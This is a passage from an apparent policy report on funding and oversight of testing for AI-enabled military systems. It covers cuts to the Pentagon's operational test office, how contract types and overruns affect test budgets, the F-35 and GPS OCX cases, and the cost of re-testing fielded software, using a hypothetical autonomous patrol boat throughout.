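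| 94 | Staff in post: 82 civilians and 12 military | 46, including 15 military | 51% |
| 89 | Civilian positions in a breakdown by unit | 30 | 66% |

The best figures for the civilian cut are 126 and 106, which come from GAO's audit, as reported in Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). Military Times' count of 94 gives a smaller percentage cut because it includes military staff, whose number could rise from 12 to 15. CBS News' figure of 118 matches neither GAO's count of authorised positions nor its count of filled ones.

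GAO's breakdown by unit adds up to 37 fewer positions than GAO's total, possibly because the breakdown has no separate rows for units that the reorganisation closed. The 82 civilians in post are also 24 fewer than the 106 filled positions, perhaps because the two counts come from different dates.

Staffing later recovered in part, but unevenly across units. Military Times (2026) reported that the office had 45 civilian positions by September 2025, and GAO's breakdown shows the same number in January 2026. The cyber assessment unit fell from ten positions to five, then recovered to nine. The naval unit, which would deal with the patrol boat, fell from 15 to six, then recovered to eight. The land warfare unit fell from 19 to four, then recovered only to five.

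The reorganisation also abolished the office's deputy director posts. The deputies had held a civilian rank roughly equivalent to a two-star general, which helped them in disputes with the services. Less senior officers took on their duties alongside their own, and now have less standing to insist when they ask, for example, the Navy to postpone a trial.

The order also interrupted the office's contracted analysis. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit research centre that works for the Pentagon, had long supplied the office with technical experts. Its president, Norton Schwartz, told staff in June 2025 that the Pentagon had ended all the institute's tasks for the office, according to CBS News. The institute also managed the Pentagon's store of raw test data. GAO found that the stoppage disrupted access to the data for about two months, just as the remaining staff were taking over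 programmes from colleagues who had left. In June 2026 GAO described the institute as providing analysis to the office, so at least some work appears to have resumed.

This disruption shows how a cut to oversight can waste money spent by the programme and the test range. They might already have paid for the patrol boat's trials, and the recordings would still exist, but the officials who needed to judge them could not access them. GAO has asked Congress to consider whether the Pentagon needs its own data store.

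### A shorter oversight list

The number of programmes under the office's oversight also fell sharply. GAO gives these totals:

| Fiscal year | Programmes on the list |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 237 |
| 2022 | 243 |
| 2023 | 266 |
| 2024 | 265 |
| 2025 | 173 |

The fall of 92 programmes does not mean that 92 weapons lost independent oversight. Some had finished testing, and the Pentagon had cancelled others. The office also merged several entries, removed some programmes from operational oversight but kept them under live-fire oversight, and decided that it no longer needed to oversee others. GAO's published totals do not divide the 92 among these reasons, so they do not show how much of the fall resulted from the loss of staff.

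Even with the shorter list, the remaining staff have more to do. GAO's breakdown shows 72 civilian positions outside the front office in May 2025 and 38 in January 2026. Dividing the 2024 and 2025 lists by these numbers gives 3.7 programmes per position before the cut and 4.6 after it, an increase of about a quarter. The comparison is rough, because some of these employees do not oversee individual programmes, but it is consistent with staff reports to GAO that they had received more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both.

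In February 2026 the oversight list included only 15 of about 110 efforts on the middle tier pathway, or 14 per cent, although Congress had provided $10.6 million in fiscal year 2024 to expand oversight of these efforts, as Military Times reported. GAO's published findings give no earlier figure, so the low coverage may predate the reorganisation.

Staff at the office told GAO that the services might use the pathway to avoid some operational and live-fire testing. The law does not explicitly require the office to oversee middle tier programmes, and GAO has asked Congress to consider whether it should. If the Navy bought the patrol boat as a middle tier prototype and the boat carried a weapon within the scope of Directive 3000.09, the Navy would still have to follow the directive. But the boat would be on the oversight list only if someone decided to add it.

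### The case for less oversight

Hegseth made a further case for speed in a November 2025 memorandum that ordered less test oversight and simpler test requirements. GAO reports that the memorandum aimed to turn the defence acquisition system into a "warfighting acquisition system" and called for a more adaptable approach to testing. In a speech that month, he said, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk".

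The reasoning is that delay also endangers troops. If a review holds up the patrol boat for six months, sailors spend those months in crewed boats that an enemy could attack. Learning-based software strengthens this argument in one respect. If the boat gets a new model every three months, a four-month outside review would finish after the fleet had already replaced the software under review.

Supporters can also point out that the services' own organisations run the tests the office oversees. According to DefenseScoop, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the change would give the combatant commands, which direct forces in the field, "greater trust". Even GAO accepts part of the case, since it found that traditional testing late in a programme does little to speed up development.

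The office's own leadership supports some of the new approach. In its annual report, DOT&E promises to use data from contractors, developmental tests and weapons already in use, and to reduce or remove the barriers between different kinds of testing. For the patrol boat, this could mean judging a release partly from recordings the fleet collected on ordinary patrols, though somebody would still have to decide whether those patrols were a fair test.

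The services' testers can run trials without help from the operational test office, but they are not as independent. The Navy's testers belong to the service that wants the boat and depend on its leadership for their budget. Congress created the office in 1983 because it doubted the information it was getting about expensive weapons. A letter from members of both armed services committees (Office of Senator Warren, 2026) cites failures of the M16 rifle in Vietnam and of the Sergeant York air-defence gun. The letter also refers to the services reducing their own test capabilities. If so, the Pentagon is relying more heavily on organisations that are shrinking.

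In its audit, GAO objected mainly that the office had lost capacity and that weapons might reach troops with undocumented shortcomings. Robert Behler, who led the office during Trump's first term, doubted that about 30 people could do everything the law requires of it, CBS News reported. The cuts drew opposition from both parties. Roger Wicker, the Republican chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, said they would amount to a reversal of congressional policy.

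The evidence on both sides has weaknesses. GAO relied heavily on interviews with employees whose colleagues had lost their jobs, and it identified a risk rather than a weapon that had failed because of the cut. The Pentagon has not published the internal review behind the reorganisation, so outsiders cannot check which functions were redundant. Congress ordered a report on how the changes had affected testing, due within 60 days of the 2026 appropriation becoming law, but the office had not delivered it by May 2026. In August the members of Congress were still asking who had calculated the $300 million saving.

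Congress has since tried to protect funding for oversight. According to the members' letter, the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Secretary to request enough money each year for the office to perform its legal duties, including funding for outside research centres. Congress can therefore judge the proposed two-thirds cut against that requirement, although officials can disagree about how much is enough.

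### What is known about AI and autonomy

No public figure shows how many of the programmes that left the oversight list use AI or autonomy. The office still covers some uncrewed systems, and its report for fiscal year 2025 has entries on the MQ-25 refuelling drone, the MQ-4C Triton surveillance drone and a family of small Army drones that launch from other aircraft. But an uncrewed aircraft may use little or no learning-based software, so these entries do not show how well the office covers AI.

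Military Times reports that the reorganisation eliminated the directorate that handled strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies, while new units for cyber and space grew back faster than most of the rest of the office. Other units may have taken over the directorate's work on AI, but no public figures show how many people now do it. GAO's interviewees named electronic warfare as the gap in expertise.

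DOT&E says its testers need more expertise in software integration and data analysis to measure the performance and risks of systems that use AI. It plans to study the Pentagon's whole test workforce to find gaps in emerging technology expertise after the recent cuts. It also completed a report the Senate Armed Services Committee had requested on testing the survivability of AI systems. The office can therefore still work on AI, but it had not measured its own shortage of expertise when it made the cuts.

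An analyst could start by comparing the 2024 and 2025 oversight lists, marking the autonomous systems, finding out why each one left the list, and checking which of them still had an approved test plan with a funded resource table. That has become harder to do from official sources. The members of Congress wrote that the Pentagon had removed all the office's unclassified annual reports from its website by 31 July 2026.

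## How contracts and overruns shift testing costs

The contract for the patrol boat's software settles who repairs a fault, who pays to repeat a failed test and whether government testers may see the data. If development costs more than planned, the money for testing may be gone before the trials begin.

### Who pays when a test fails

The Pentagon can pay a firm fixed price, reimburse a company's costs, license software, or buy the software's output as a service. It can also sign an other transaction agreement, a flexible arrangement outside most procurement regulations. The table shows the usual pattern, though individual clauses can change it.

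| Agreement | Repairing the fault | Repeating the test | Access to test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm fixed price | The company pays, if the contract defines a pass | The company pays its own staff, and the Navy usually pays for the range and targets | Whatever the contract lists |
| Cost reimbursement | The Navy pays, though the company may lose part of its fee | The Navy pays | Often broad, because the government funded the development |
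| Licence or service | The vendor pays, but may choose when | The Navy pays for its own tests | Often only the software's outputs |
| Other transaction | Negotiable | Negotiable | Negotiable |

Under a firm fixed price, the Navy can still end up paying for repeated tests. Suppose the company must repeat the whole test campaign at its own expense until the boat completes 2,995 missions without a failure. If the boat is ten times better than the requirement, each release will need an average of 1.35 campaigns, and the repeats will cost the company about $1.1 million. If the boat is only twice as good as the requirement, the average is almost 4.5 campaigns and the repeats cost about $11 million. Nobody knows at signing how good the boat will be, so a cautious company will raise its price or refuse the clause. Either way, the Navy pays for the repeats, and if the company raises its price, their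 cost is hidden in the price of the software.

A fixed price can also fail to hold when the buyer keeps changing the requirements, or needs the product too much to let the company fail. According to *Performance of the Defense Acquisition System, 2014* (2014), a Pentagon study, fixed-price contracts are at times almost indistinguishable from cost-reimbursement contracts. The study gives the example of the Expeditionary Combat Support System, which the Air Force cancelled.

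Most of the AI contracts GAO examined in its 2026 review were for services. The auditors think a service often suits AI better than a one-off product, because models need continual assessment. But a service contract may let the vendor decide when to change the model. If the patrol boat's vendor issued a new version every month instead of every quarter, testing each one fully would raise the Navy's yearly bill from $16.6 million to about $42 million. The Navy could avoid this increase with a clause that lets it keep an approved version until it has tested the next one.

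In July 2025 the Pentagon signed other transaction agreements worth up to $200 million each with four leading AI companies. GAO says such agreements can attract companies that worry about their intellectual property or about government accounting rules, at the risk of less accountability and transparency. Negotiators also have more terms to remember to include. If they leave out repeat tests, the Navy may have to bargain for them after a failure.

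### Data rights

Besides the finished boat, independent testers need the right to run its software in a simulator and a list of the model's training images so that they can test it on new ones. To compare live and simulated missions closely, they need internal records such as the software's confidence in each identification. The Navy also needs the right to share all this with the operational test office and its outside analysts.

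Companies have reasons to refuse to share training data and internal records, which can reveal how a product works to rivals that may compete for the next contract. The government's rights to this material depend partly on who paid for the development, so it may start with weak rights when it buys a model that a company built with its own money.

Without the right to use the patrol boat's software in a simulator, the Navy would have to spend about $57 million more per release on live missions or accept a much weaker claim, just as it would if the simulator were invalid. A vendor that knows this can charge heavily for permission once the Navy has bought the boats, but may charge little while several vendors are still competing.

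Some licence restrictions make a test impossible whatever the budget. Testers cannot do adversarial testing if the licence forbids attempts to break the software, and they may be unable to run the model on the boat if the licence requires it to stay on the vendor's computers.

Officials at all five agencies in GAO's review had difficulty with data and intellectual property rights. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) could not share the results of its storm-damage software with federal and state partners, because it had not obtained the rights when it awarded the contract. Officials on Maven, the Pentagon's image-analysis programme, held a two-day meeting on data rights with lawyers and contracting staff but still wanted more training.

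### Three AI purchases

Software licences can leave less money for testing. The Army rejected an offer for its XM30 combat vehicle that would have cost about $300,000 per vehicle a year. The total was more than $500 million a year, which implies a fleet of roughly 1,700 vehicles and a cost of more than $10 billion over 20 years. If the same price applied to test vehicles, licences for ten of them would have cost $3 million a year before any trials began. GAO does not report whether the offer included testing or updates. The Army is looking for a cheaper licensing model.

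Charging by use is one alternative. The General Services Administration chose it for a chatbot service because it expected most employees to use the service lightly. Testers are heavy users, however, and at a hypothetical charge of $200 per simulated mission, the patrol boat's 11,380 simulated missions a year would cost an extra $2.3 million or so. A buyer can ask for free or cheaper use during tests, but has to do so before signing the contract.

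FEMA gave up contract terms on testing to save time. It wanted generative AI to help local communities write plans for natural disasters, and officials decided that awarding a new contract would make them miss important deadlines. They used an existing contract instead, which limited the AI terms they could add, so they could not require the vendor to run tests after the award to improve the planning features. FEMA had retired the software by February 2026, though GAO does not link this to the missing tests. Such time pressure is common. Senior officials at the Department of Veterans Affairs said that a conventional contract can take two years to award.

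Maven's early contracts lacked well-defined requirements, so officials could not hold vendors to the weekly deliveries the programme depended on. If a test shows that a model misses a third of the vehicles in an image, but the contract sets no performance standard, the vendor has not breached the contract and the government may have to pay for the improvement. Officials have since added measures of model performance to follow-on contracts.

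Suppose the Navy copied Maven's later use of small trial contracts for the patrol boat, paying four vendors $1 million each and running 30 live missions with each product. The trial would cost $6.4 million in total, compared with $100 million for full development. Software that fails on 1 mission in 10 would have a 96 per cent chance of failing at least once in 30 missions, but the chance would be only 26 per cent for software that fails on 1 in 100. A small trial can therefore eliminate poor products but cannot show that a good one is reliable enough. The trial would also give the Navy a chance to negotiate for test data and repeat tests while the vendors still have competitors.

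### What an overrun leaves for testing

Even a well-written contract does not protect the Navy's own test budget. Most trials come late, after engineers have spent the development money. If the programme has a fixed ceiling, then

money left for testing = ceiling − actual development cost

The patrol boat's first estimate allowed $100 million for development and $20 million for initial testing, so assume a ceiling of $120 million.

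| Growth in development cost | Actual development cost | Left for testing |
|---|---|---|
| None | $100 million | $20 million |
| 5% | $105 million | $15 million |
| 10% | $110 million | $10 million |
| 15% | $115 million | $5 million |
| 20% | $120 million | Nothing |

Development costs five times as much as testing, so a 10 per cent overrun in development halves the $20 million test budget. That cut can eliminate everything except the building of the simulator. Suppose the budget allots $10 million to building the simulator, $3 million to validating it, $4 million to test images and $3 million to adversarial testing. Engineers build the simulator early, so its $10 million has already been spent when the overrun appears. The overrun then takes the $10 million meant for validation, images and adversarial tests. The Navy would own a simulator that nobody had checked, and could not safely count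 its results towards the 2,995 missions.

### Cutting, deferring and overlapping tests

The manager can cut tests, which saves money immediately but removes evidence. This is sometimes sensible. In its fiscal year 2014 report, DOT&E itself suggested skipping planned operational tests of the F-35 fighter, a naval radar and a minehunting system, because known faults meant the tests would reveal little.

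A Space Force programme for missile-warning satellites dropped its planned digital twin, a virtual copy of the satellite, around 2021 because of cost and schedule, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026). Testers later found many faults in the payload's flight software, and the subcontractor hired more testers and worked around the clock. The programme had other simulations, so it is unclear whether the twin would have revealed the faults sooner.

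Deferring a test moves its cost into a later budget. If the Navy keeps building boats in the meantime, faults become more expensive to fix. Suppose the manager postpones the $10 million of tests for two years while the shipyard builds ten boats. The tests then show that the cameras need a different mounting, which costs $2 million to change on a finished boat but would have cost $200,000 during construction. The Navy pays $20 million for the changes instead of $2 million, and still has to pay for the tests.

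The Army's augmented-reality headset shows the risk on a larger scale. The programme made nearly 10,000 units of its first two versions, which did not meet soldiers' needs. GAO reports that the headsets will go into storage, though the Army may use some for testing.

Overlap brings equipment to the forces sooner if the tests go well. It is also less risky when the fault is only in the software, because engineers can send one corrected release to all ten boats. That advantage disappears if the correction needs a more powerful computer.

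### Protecting the money

A reserve protects the testing money only if it is large enough and the right person controls it. If the Navy raises the patrol boat's ceiling to $130 million and holds the extra $10 million for development problems, a 10 per cent overrun leaves the $20 million for testing intact, but a 15 per cent overrun takes $5 million from it.

The Navy could instead keep the $120 million ceiling and give control of the $20 million to its operational testers, much as the Air Force does with money for operational tests. The manager would then have to respond to a $10 million overrun by dropping features or asking for more money, and either choice would make the overrun visible. But if the software is late, the protected money may sit unused and may expire before the trials begin.

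The F-35 programme once cut testing to rebuild its management reserve, which pays for unforeseen problems. By the time GAO published *Joint Strike Fighter* (2008), the programme had spent two-thirds of its budgeted development money and completed about half the work. Facing a probable overrun on the contract, officials reduced test resources rather than ask for more money or time. This raised the reserve from about $400 million to about $1 billion. The plan skipped intermediate flight-test points, combined tests in shared flights and moved some work to ground laboratories and a separate test aircraft.

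The operational test office and other defence offices objected that the plan left too little for developmental testing and did not solve the problems that had drained the reserve. GAO agreed. The Pentagon replied that the plan was cost-effective and the risk manageable.

### The F-35

The F-35 has a pilot, so it offers little evidence of how uncrewed programmes perform, but its history shows what can happen when software, testing and production overlap. In 2009 GAO warned that the Pentagon might buy 360 of the jets, for $57 billion, before completing developmental flight tests. The estimated cost of acquiring the whole fleet rose from $233 billion in 2001 to almost $396 billion by 2012. GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2025) names inadequate knowledge and heavy overlap as major causes of the programme's cost growth, but does not say how much the earlier test cuts contributed.

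Initial operational testing ended in September 2023, about 17 years after production began. The final trials used the Joint Simulation Environment, in which pilots fly simulated F-35s against dense enemy defences. DOT&E considered the simulator critical to an adequate test because open-air ranges could not present so many threats at once. DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)* records that the Pentagon approved full-rate production in March 2024, during a nearly year-long pause in accepting new jets.

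The simulator needs a new model of the aircraft when the software changes. Engineers began installing the latest model in August 2024, and the programme does not expect to finish validating it for operational tests until fiscal year 2027. After that, the programme plans to fund only two more models under the initial contract for Block 4, the current set of upgrades. Any others will need new funding and contracts. DOT&E's fiscal year 2025 review, *F-35 Lightning II*, calls the shortage unacceptable and asks the programme to fund a model for every release that adds capabilities.

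Live testing is short of resources too. Testers need eight fully equipped jets for most missions, which means modifying 12 because some will be under repair. Funding and contracting delays have made it difficult to modify that many. The programme also carried out only three of nine planned cyber tests in fiscal year 2025 and deferred the others, mainly because the test team had lost staff but partly because of the programme's funding priorities.

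More money would not have solved the main problem, which was unstable software. DOT&E compares three successive releases:

| Release | Versions planned | Versions needed | Planned fielding | Actual fielding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30R06 | 4 | 7 | April 2021 | September 2021 |
| 30R07 | 3 | 8 | May 2022 | May 2022 |
| 30R08 | 3 | At least 13 | March 2023 | Not by end of September 2025 |

The programme planned ten versions and needed at least 28. The second release arrived on time but without all its planned capabilities. Testers halted operational testing of the third release in February 2024 because of critical faults and poor stability, and partly resumed it that October. In fiscal year 2025 they wrote 17 deficiency reports on that release, many about functions that had worked in earlier ones. DOT&E took this as a sign of inadequate regression testing. A budget for three versions would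 have been far too small, but extra test flights in 2024 would mostly have confirmed that the software was not ready.

Many Block 4 upgrades depend on Technology Refresh 3 (TR-3), a set of new computers, displays and software, so engineers could not fix everything by sending out new software. The Pentagon awarded the TR-3 work in 2018 for $712 million and is absorbing $1.14 billion in extra costs, according to The Edge Singapore. To restart deliveries, the programme installed a reduced version of the software that switched off some combat functions already available on older jets. By the end of September 2025, it had delivered 158 jets with TR-3, and none of those delivered to the American services was ready for combat.

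The F-35's payment terms gave its manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, conflicting incentives. *US has accepted 36 upgraded F-35s since lifting delivery pause* (Losey, 2024) reported that the Pentagon was withholding $5 million per jet until the new aircraft could fly in combat, which would total $180 million if it applied to all 36. But GAO found that the programme had also paid contractors hundreds of millions of dollars in fees meant to encourage on-time delivery, under terms that still paid part of the fee for aircraft up to 60 days late. All 110 jets that Lockheed Martin delivered in 2024 were late, by an average of 238 days.

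Block 4's cost grew from $10.6 billion to $16.5 billion in the Pentagon's 2021 estimate, the latest GAO had in 2025. The programme has since reduced its scope and expects to finish in 2031 at the earliest, five years later than planned. Lockheed Martin expected to begin delivering combat-capable TR-3 jets in 2026. Marine Corps Times' *Only 1 in 4 F-35s is fully mission capable, GAO finds* (June 2026) reported that the fleet could perform all its assigned missions only 25 per cent of the time in fiscal year 2025. Air Force officials blamed part of that year's decline on scarce parts, corrosion and new jets with delayed software.

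### The GPS ground system

The Space Force's Next Generation Operational Control System, or OCX, was meant to control the GPS satellites. Via Satellite (2026) reported that its estimated cost had risen from $3.9 billion in November 2012 to more than $7 billion and that the system was a decade late. Raytheon developed it under a contract that reimbursed costs and added fees for performance, so the government paid for much of the extra work.

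The Space Force accepted OCX from Raytheon in July 2025 after several years of factory tests. Officials first had to approve a number of deviations and waivers. The Pentagon's developmental testing office supported acceptance, although the system did not meet a requirement for keeping GPS time accurate and the office saw a high risk of cyber attack. The government then tested functions that nobody had tested before, including moving satellites and scheduling work. GAO reports that these tests increased the backlog of faults, some of them in mission-critical functions.

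Between September and November 2025 the Space Force compared the cost and schedule of finishing OCX with those of upgrading the existing control system, and concluded that OCX was much riskier. The Pentagon cancelled the programme on 17 April 2026, and the existing system will stay in use with further upgrades. U.S. Space Force's *USSF terminates program for the Global Positioning System Next Generation Operational Control* (2026) put the cost at about $6.27 billion as of January, including government testing. GAO's figure is more than $7 billion, perhaps partly because its annual assessment uses 2025 dollars. Because of the cancellation, GPS satellites already in orbit cannot make full use of some of their most advanced functions.

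None of these accounts attributes the failure to a shortage of test money. Programme officials blamed technical problems, poor systems engineering and Raytheon's performance. Most of the money had been spent by the time the system was tested with real satellites and user equipment. Those tests revealed problems that could have endangered the existing GPS service, and the Space Force stopped before putting OCX in control.

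The two programmes suggest that an overrun uses up the test budget only if officials refuse to raise the ceiling, as they did on the F-35 in 2007. If they keep raising it, as they did for OCX, testing may still go ahead, but too late to save much money.

### Whether testing causes delay

The operational test office has studied several times whether testing delays programmes. In a 2011 article, Gilmore, then the office's director, reported that test results were more likely to delay a programme than the testing itself. Managers who cut tests, however, often argue that testing holds up programmes.

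A larger study in August 2014 covered 115 programmes with delays of between six months and 15 years, some of which the Pentagon eventually cancelled. DOT&E (2014) concluded that testing itself does not cause delays. Problems in conducting tests, as opposed to faults that the tests revealed, contributed to 26 of the delays, or 23 per cent, but DOT&E found that they were the least common cause and never the only one. The most common cause was a performance problem found in developmental or operational testing.

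DOT&E's *Reasons Behind Program Delays 2017 Update* (2018) lists the causes of delay for each programme. Full-rate production of the Patriot PAC-3 missile was at least 17 years late, for programmatic reasons and because of problems found in operational testing. The THAAD missile defence system reached the Army ten years late. Its listed causes also included problems in conducting tests, along with manufacturing or software difficulties, programmatic reasons, and faults found in developmental and operational testing.

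The office had an interest in the 2014 study's findings. Inside Defense noted at the time that the study could help the office's supporters in an expected fight in Congress over its independence. The headline figures also count causes of delay without measuring how many months each one added, so a programme that waited a year for a test range and a month for a repair would count once under each cause.

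The studies do not show whether earlier testing would have shortened the delays. Suppose the patrol boat's software confuses fishing vessels with warships. If a simulator run reveals the fault in the first year, engineers might correct it in a week. If nobody finds it until the final sea trials, they could have to retrain the model, book the range again and repeat 150 live missions. The office would attribute that delay to a fault in the boat, although much of it would come from testing too late.

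## Who pays to re-test software after it is fielded

After the patrol boat enters service, the development money runs out, but changes to the software or to the conditions in which the boat works keep weakening the evidence from its trials. When only the conditions change, there is no new release to prompt anyone to re-test.

### Six events that call for new evidence

The table applies the funding rules described earlier to six such events. Real programmes would differ in the details.

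| Event | Who notices | Who can order a test | Which money probably pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | The Navy office that manages the boat | The same office | Research for a new ability, operations for a repair |
| New camera | The same office | The same office | Procurement |
| New theatre | The commander who sends the boats | The managing office, if somebody tells it | Operations |
| Enemy adaptation | Crews or intelligence analysts | The managing office, at the fleet's request | Operations for the trial, research for a new ability |
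| Supplier's model update | The supplier, and the Navy if the contract requires notice | The managing office, if it can refuse the update | Operations |
| Declining accuracy | Analysts, if somebody pays them to look | The managing office | Operations |

The managing office knows months ahead that a retrained model or a new camera is coming, so it can budget for the trials along with the change. The other four events may come with little warning, too late to include in a budget the Navy began preparing two years earlier. The office would then have to take the $3.1 million for a full test campaign from repairs or other updates.

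A move to a new theatre is easy to miss because nobody changes the software. The commander who sends the boats to unfamiliar waters is making an ordinary decision about ships and may not think to tell the testers. People who find a weakness may also fail to record it. In its review of AI purchases, GAO reports that Federal Emergency Management Agency officials found their storm-damage model had difficulty distinguishing between types of dwelling. They told the vendor but did not document the problem, so colleagues using the same contract elsewhere might not have learned of it.

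Suppliers can also add AI that the buyer did not request. The General Services Administration (GSA) bought software to track building maintenance, and the vendor included a chatbot that no requirement called for. A buyer would have no reason to budget for testing a feature it did not request.

### An update that stalled

The Army has had trouble getting even a simple update to users of its Common Remotely Operated Weapons Station, which lets a gunner fire from inside a vehicle. The station is not autonomous, but it depends on software. Operators can damage it by switching it on with the travel locks engaged, so the Army wrote an update that warns them.

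According to GAO's *Weapon System Sustainment* (2026), the Army planned to release the update in February 2023 but didn't release it until August 2024. The Army gave units 120 days to install it. By July 2025, units had reported installing it on fewer than half of the weapon stations.

Army officials did not monitor the installations until GAO asked about them. The officials who issued the instruction had no authority to make units comply. Programme officials also said units may have lacked people to install the software, and there may have been too little money to ship the discs. GAO estimates that finishing the installations would save more than $130 million over about 30 years.

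If the same thing happened to the patrol boat, the Navy could spend $3.1 million testing a release that half the fleet was not using. Analysts would also have to monitor two models at once, and the enemy might have learned to fool the older one.

### Where re-testing goes in the accounts

Operating and support costs run from a system's first deployment until it leaves service, and have historically made up about 70 per cent of its life-cycle cost. They include crews, fuel, parts and repairs as well as software, so the 70 per cent figure does not show how much re-testing costs.

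Analysts estimate these costs one element at a time. According to DAU's *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)*, guidance from the Pentagon's university for acquisition staff, the military departments must update the estimate every year once a system is first ready for use. They must also compare it with earlier estimates and record the reasons for any differences.

CAPE, the Pentagon's cost office, publishes the standard list of elements. Roye and Kaduru (2025), in *Enterprise Visibility and Management of Operating and Support Cost (EVAMOSC)*, reproduce its latest version, which has 24 elements in five categories. None of the 24 is testing. The patrol boat's re-testing would probably be spread across several of them:

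| Work | Likely element |
|---|---|
| Trials of a release that repairs faults | Software maintenance |
| Trials of a new camera | Hardware modifications |
| Trials of a new ability | Capability and performance improvements, or research money outside support costs |
| Trials of unchanged software in new waters | Other sustaining support |
| Sailors on borrowed target vessels | Operations manpower, in the lending squadron's accounts |

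GAO's rule that cost estimates should be complete also applies to work on fielded software. GAO's *Software Operations and Maintenance* lists fixing faults, adapting software to a changed environment and adding functions as maintenance work. It likens adding a capability to a small development project, with the same cost drivers. An estimator who follows this advice will include re-testing, but readers may not be able to find it in the finished estimate.

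Records of actual spending have gaps too. GAO found that programmes had sometimes classed modernisation as research because it involved new development, which kept the cost out of the support databases. Some contractor costs were missing because the Pentagon had not clearly required companies to report them. CAPE is building a single database of actual support costs, open only to Pentagon analysts and certain contractors. It covered about 3,150 weapon systems by April 2025, but Roye and Kaduru note that many of the Pentagon's financial systems lack the detail to link a cost to a particular weapon.

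Software maintenance was hard to price before learning-based software arrived. Reifer (2010) warned that the models used to estimate its cost did not always cover all the work. *How Much Does Software Maintenance Cost?*, a 2015 Army briefing, described spending that came from several funding sources and did not match the work it paid for.

The Army then began to collect better data. Jones (2017) describes a study in which programmes were asked for the effort, cost and dates of each software release. A later presentation by Jones covers 1,041 releases from 192 programmes and lists test support and test facilities among the types of cost. The Pentagon can therefore record what a release costs, at least for conventional software.

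### Fourteen systems with critical cost growth

Until December 2025, the law required the military departments to tell Congress about critical growth in a system's support costs, meaning that the new estimate was at least 25 per cent above the most recent independent estimate or at least 50 per cent above the original baseline. The department then had to submit a plan to reduce the cost or certify that national security required the increase.

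GAO examined all 36 reviews that the departments completed for fiscal years 2023 and 2024. Fourteen systems had critical growth, seven in the Army and seven in the Navy. The Air Force reported none. Most systems had several causes:

| Reported cause | Systems affected, out of 14 |
|---|---|
| Longer service life | 12 |
| More units bought | 11 |
| Costs missing from the earlier estimate | 11 |
| Unplanned costs, such as fuel, parts or crew | 10 |
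| Improved capabilities | 8 |
| Heavier use | 5 |

The missing costs included software work. The estimate for the Army's Gray Eagle drone rose by 31 per cent, or $4.6 billion, partly because the earlier estimate had left out contractor engineering on hardware and software. The Army had also left out software maintenance for new variants of the Stryker armoured vehicle. GAO does not say how much of either increase came from software, and it gives no separate figure for re-testing.

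Based on reliability tests of its stockpile, the Army extended the Javelin anti-tank missile's expected useful life from 20 to 25 years. This raised the estimate of total support costs but delayed the need for replacements.

Even leaving re-testing out of the budget entirely might not have counted as critical cost growth. Suppose the Navy first estimated that supporting its patrol boats would cost $1 billion over ten years, and left out the $166 million for testing releases. Adding it would raise the estimate by 16.6 per cent, which is below both limits. The omission would reach the 25 per cent limit only if all other support cost $664 million or less. The reporting law might also not have applied to a small autonomy programme, because it covered only major programmes and the largest middle tier ones.

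### The end of the duty to report growth

The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 removed the requirement to report this growth to Congress, but the departments must still review their systems and send Congress reports. The amended law, reproduced in *Title 10 Armed Forces*, now requires these reports to summarise what a department has done to meet readiness goals "in the most cost-effective manner practicable".

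Under Pentagon guidance, the departments will also continue to prepare independent estimates every five years. The Pentagon could therefore still calculate cost growth, but the law no longer requires it to report that growth to Congress. GAO also no longer has to examine the reviews.

The old measure had faults. Support for the Navy's Arleigh Burke destroyers cost 67 per cent more than in the previous estimate, but only 26 per cent more per ship, because the Navy had bought more ships. Six of the 36 systems had no usable earlier estimate for comparison, a problem GAO had also found with nine of 25 in the fiscal year 2022 round. The Army and Navy certified the cost growth in all 14 systems as necessary, so none of the systems needed a plan to reduce costs.

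The reporting duty sometimes led to closer scrutiny. For fiscal year 2022, the Army had to explain a 335 per cent increase for its remotely operated weapon station. It submitted a plan that included the software update, which GAO later found had stalled. Removing the duty hides little about re-testing costs, because the reports never listed them separately, but it gives Congress one fewer occasion to ask why an estimate left out software work.

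The same section of the act may give re-testing a stronger advocate. War on the Rocks, an online defence publication, reports that the section makes the product support manager, who looks after a system in service, equal in rank to the programme manager. If the Navy made this manager responsible for re-testing the patrol boat, a named official would be responsible for the cost, but would still need money to cover it.

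### Five years of building, then maintenance

Officials at the Army's Project Linchpin told GAO that the usual practice of developing a system for five years and then moving it to operations and maintenance does not reflect how AI works. Under that plan, training and testing are treated as finished at the time of the move, even though retraining continues for years afterward.

For the patrol boat, the traditional plan might provide $120 million for development and initial testing over five years, followed by a small maintenance budget. If that budget covered the simulator's upkeep and one fully tested release a year, re-testing would cost about $7.1 million a year instead of $16.6 million. But the fleet would use each model for a year instead of three months, so an enemy who found a way to fool the cameras just after a release could exploit it for most of that year.

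The objection to traditional budgeting applies mainly to software. A hull still has a design phase and a long period of repair, so the Navy can reasonably budget for it in the old way. Linchpin officials gave GAO no figures for the size of the shortfall under the traditional plan. Their programme has a contract for test and evaluation services, so they can price at least part of its testing.

### Testing a new version before paying more for it

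GSA tests leading chatbots to support USAi, a platform that gives civilian agencies access to models from several companies. It runs the same tests on each model and uses the results to judge whether a new version is worth its higher price. It also tests products for reliability before awarding multi-year contracts.

The Navy could use the same method on the patrol boat. Suppose a supplier wants an extra $2 million a year for a model that it says will cut the rate of misidentified vessels from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. With about 2,300 simulated encounters for each version, the Navy would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an improvement of that size at the usual 5 per cent significance level. At $50 each, the encounters for both versions would cost about $230,000. If the Navy found no improvement, it could refuse the new version and save the higher fee and the cost of a full test campaign.

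The Department of Veterans Affairs made a similar judgement about software that searched survey responses for signs of suicidal thoughts. It retired the software in January 2023 because the improvement over existing tools did not justify the extra cost.

USAi is easier to test than a weapon. Its testers can question a chatbot without boats, fuel or target vessels, and no enemy is trying to deceive it. GAO does not report what the tests cost or whether they have led GSA to refuse a new version. Still, GSA treats testing as part of deciding what to buy, which gives its budget officials a reason to fund the tests.

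### Three ways to expose the cost

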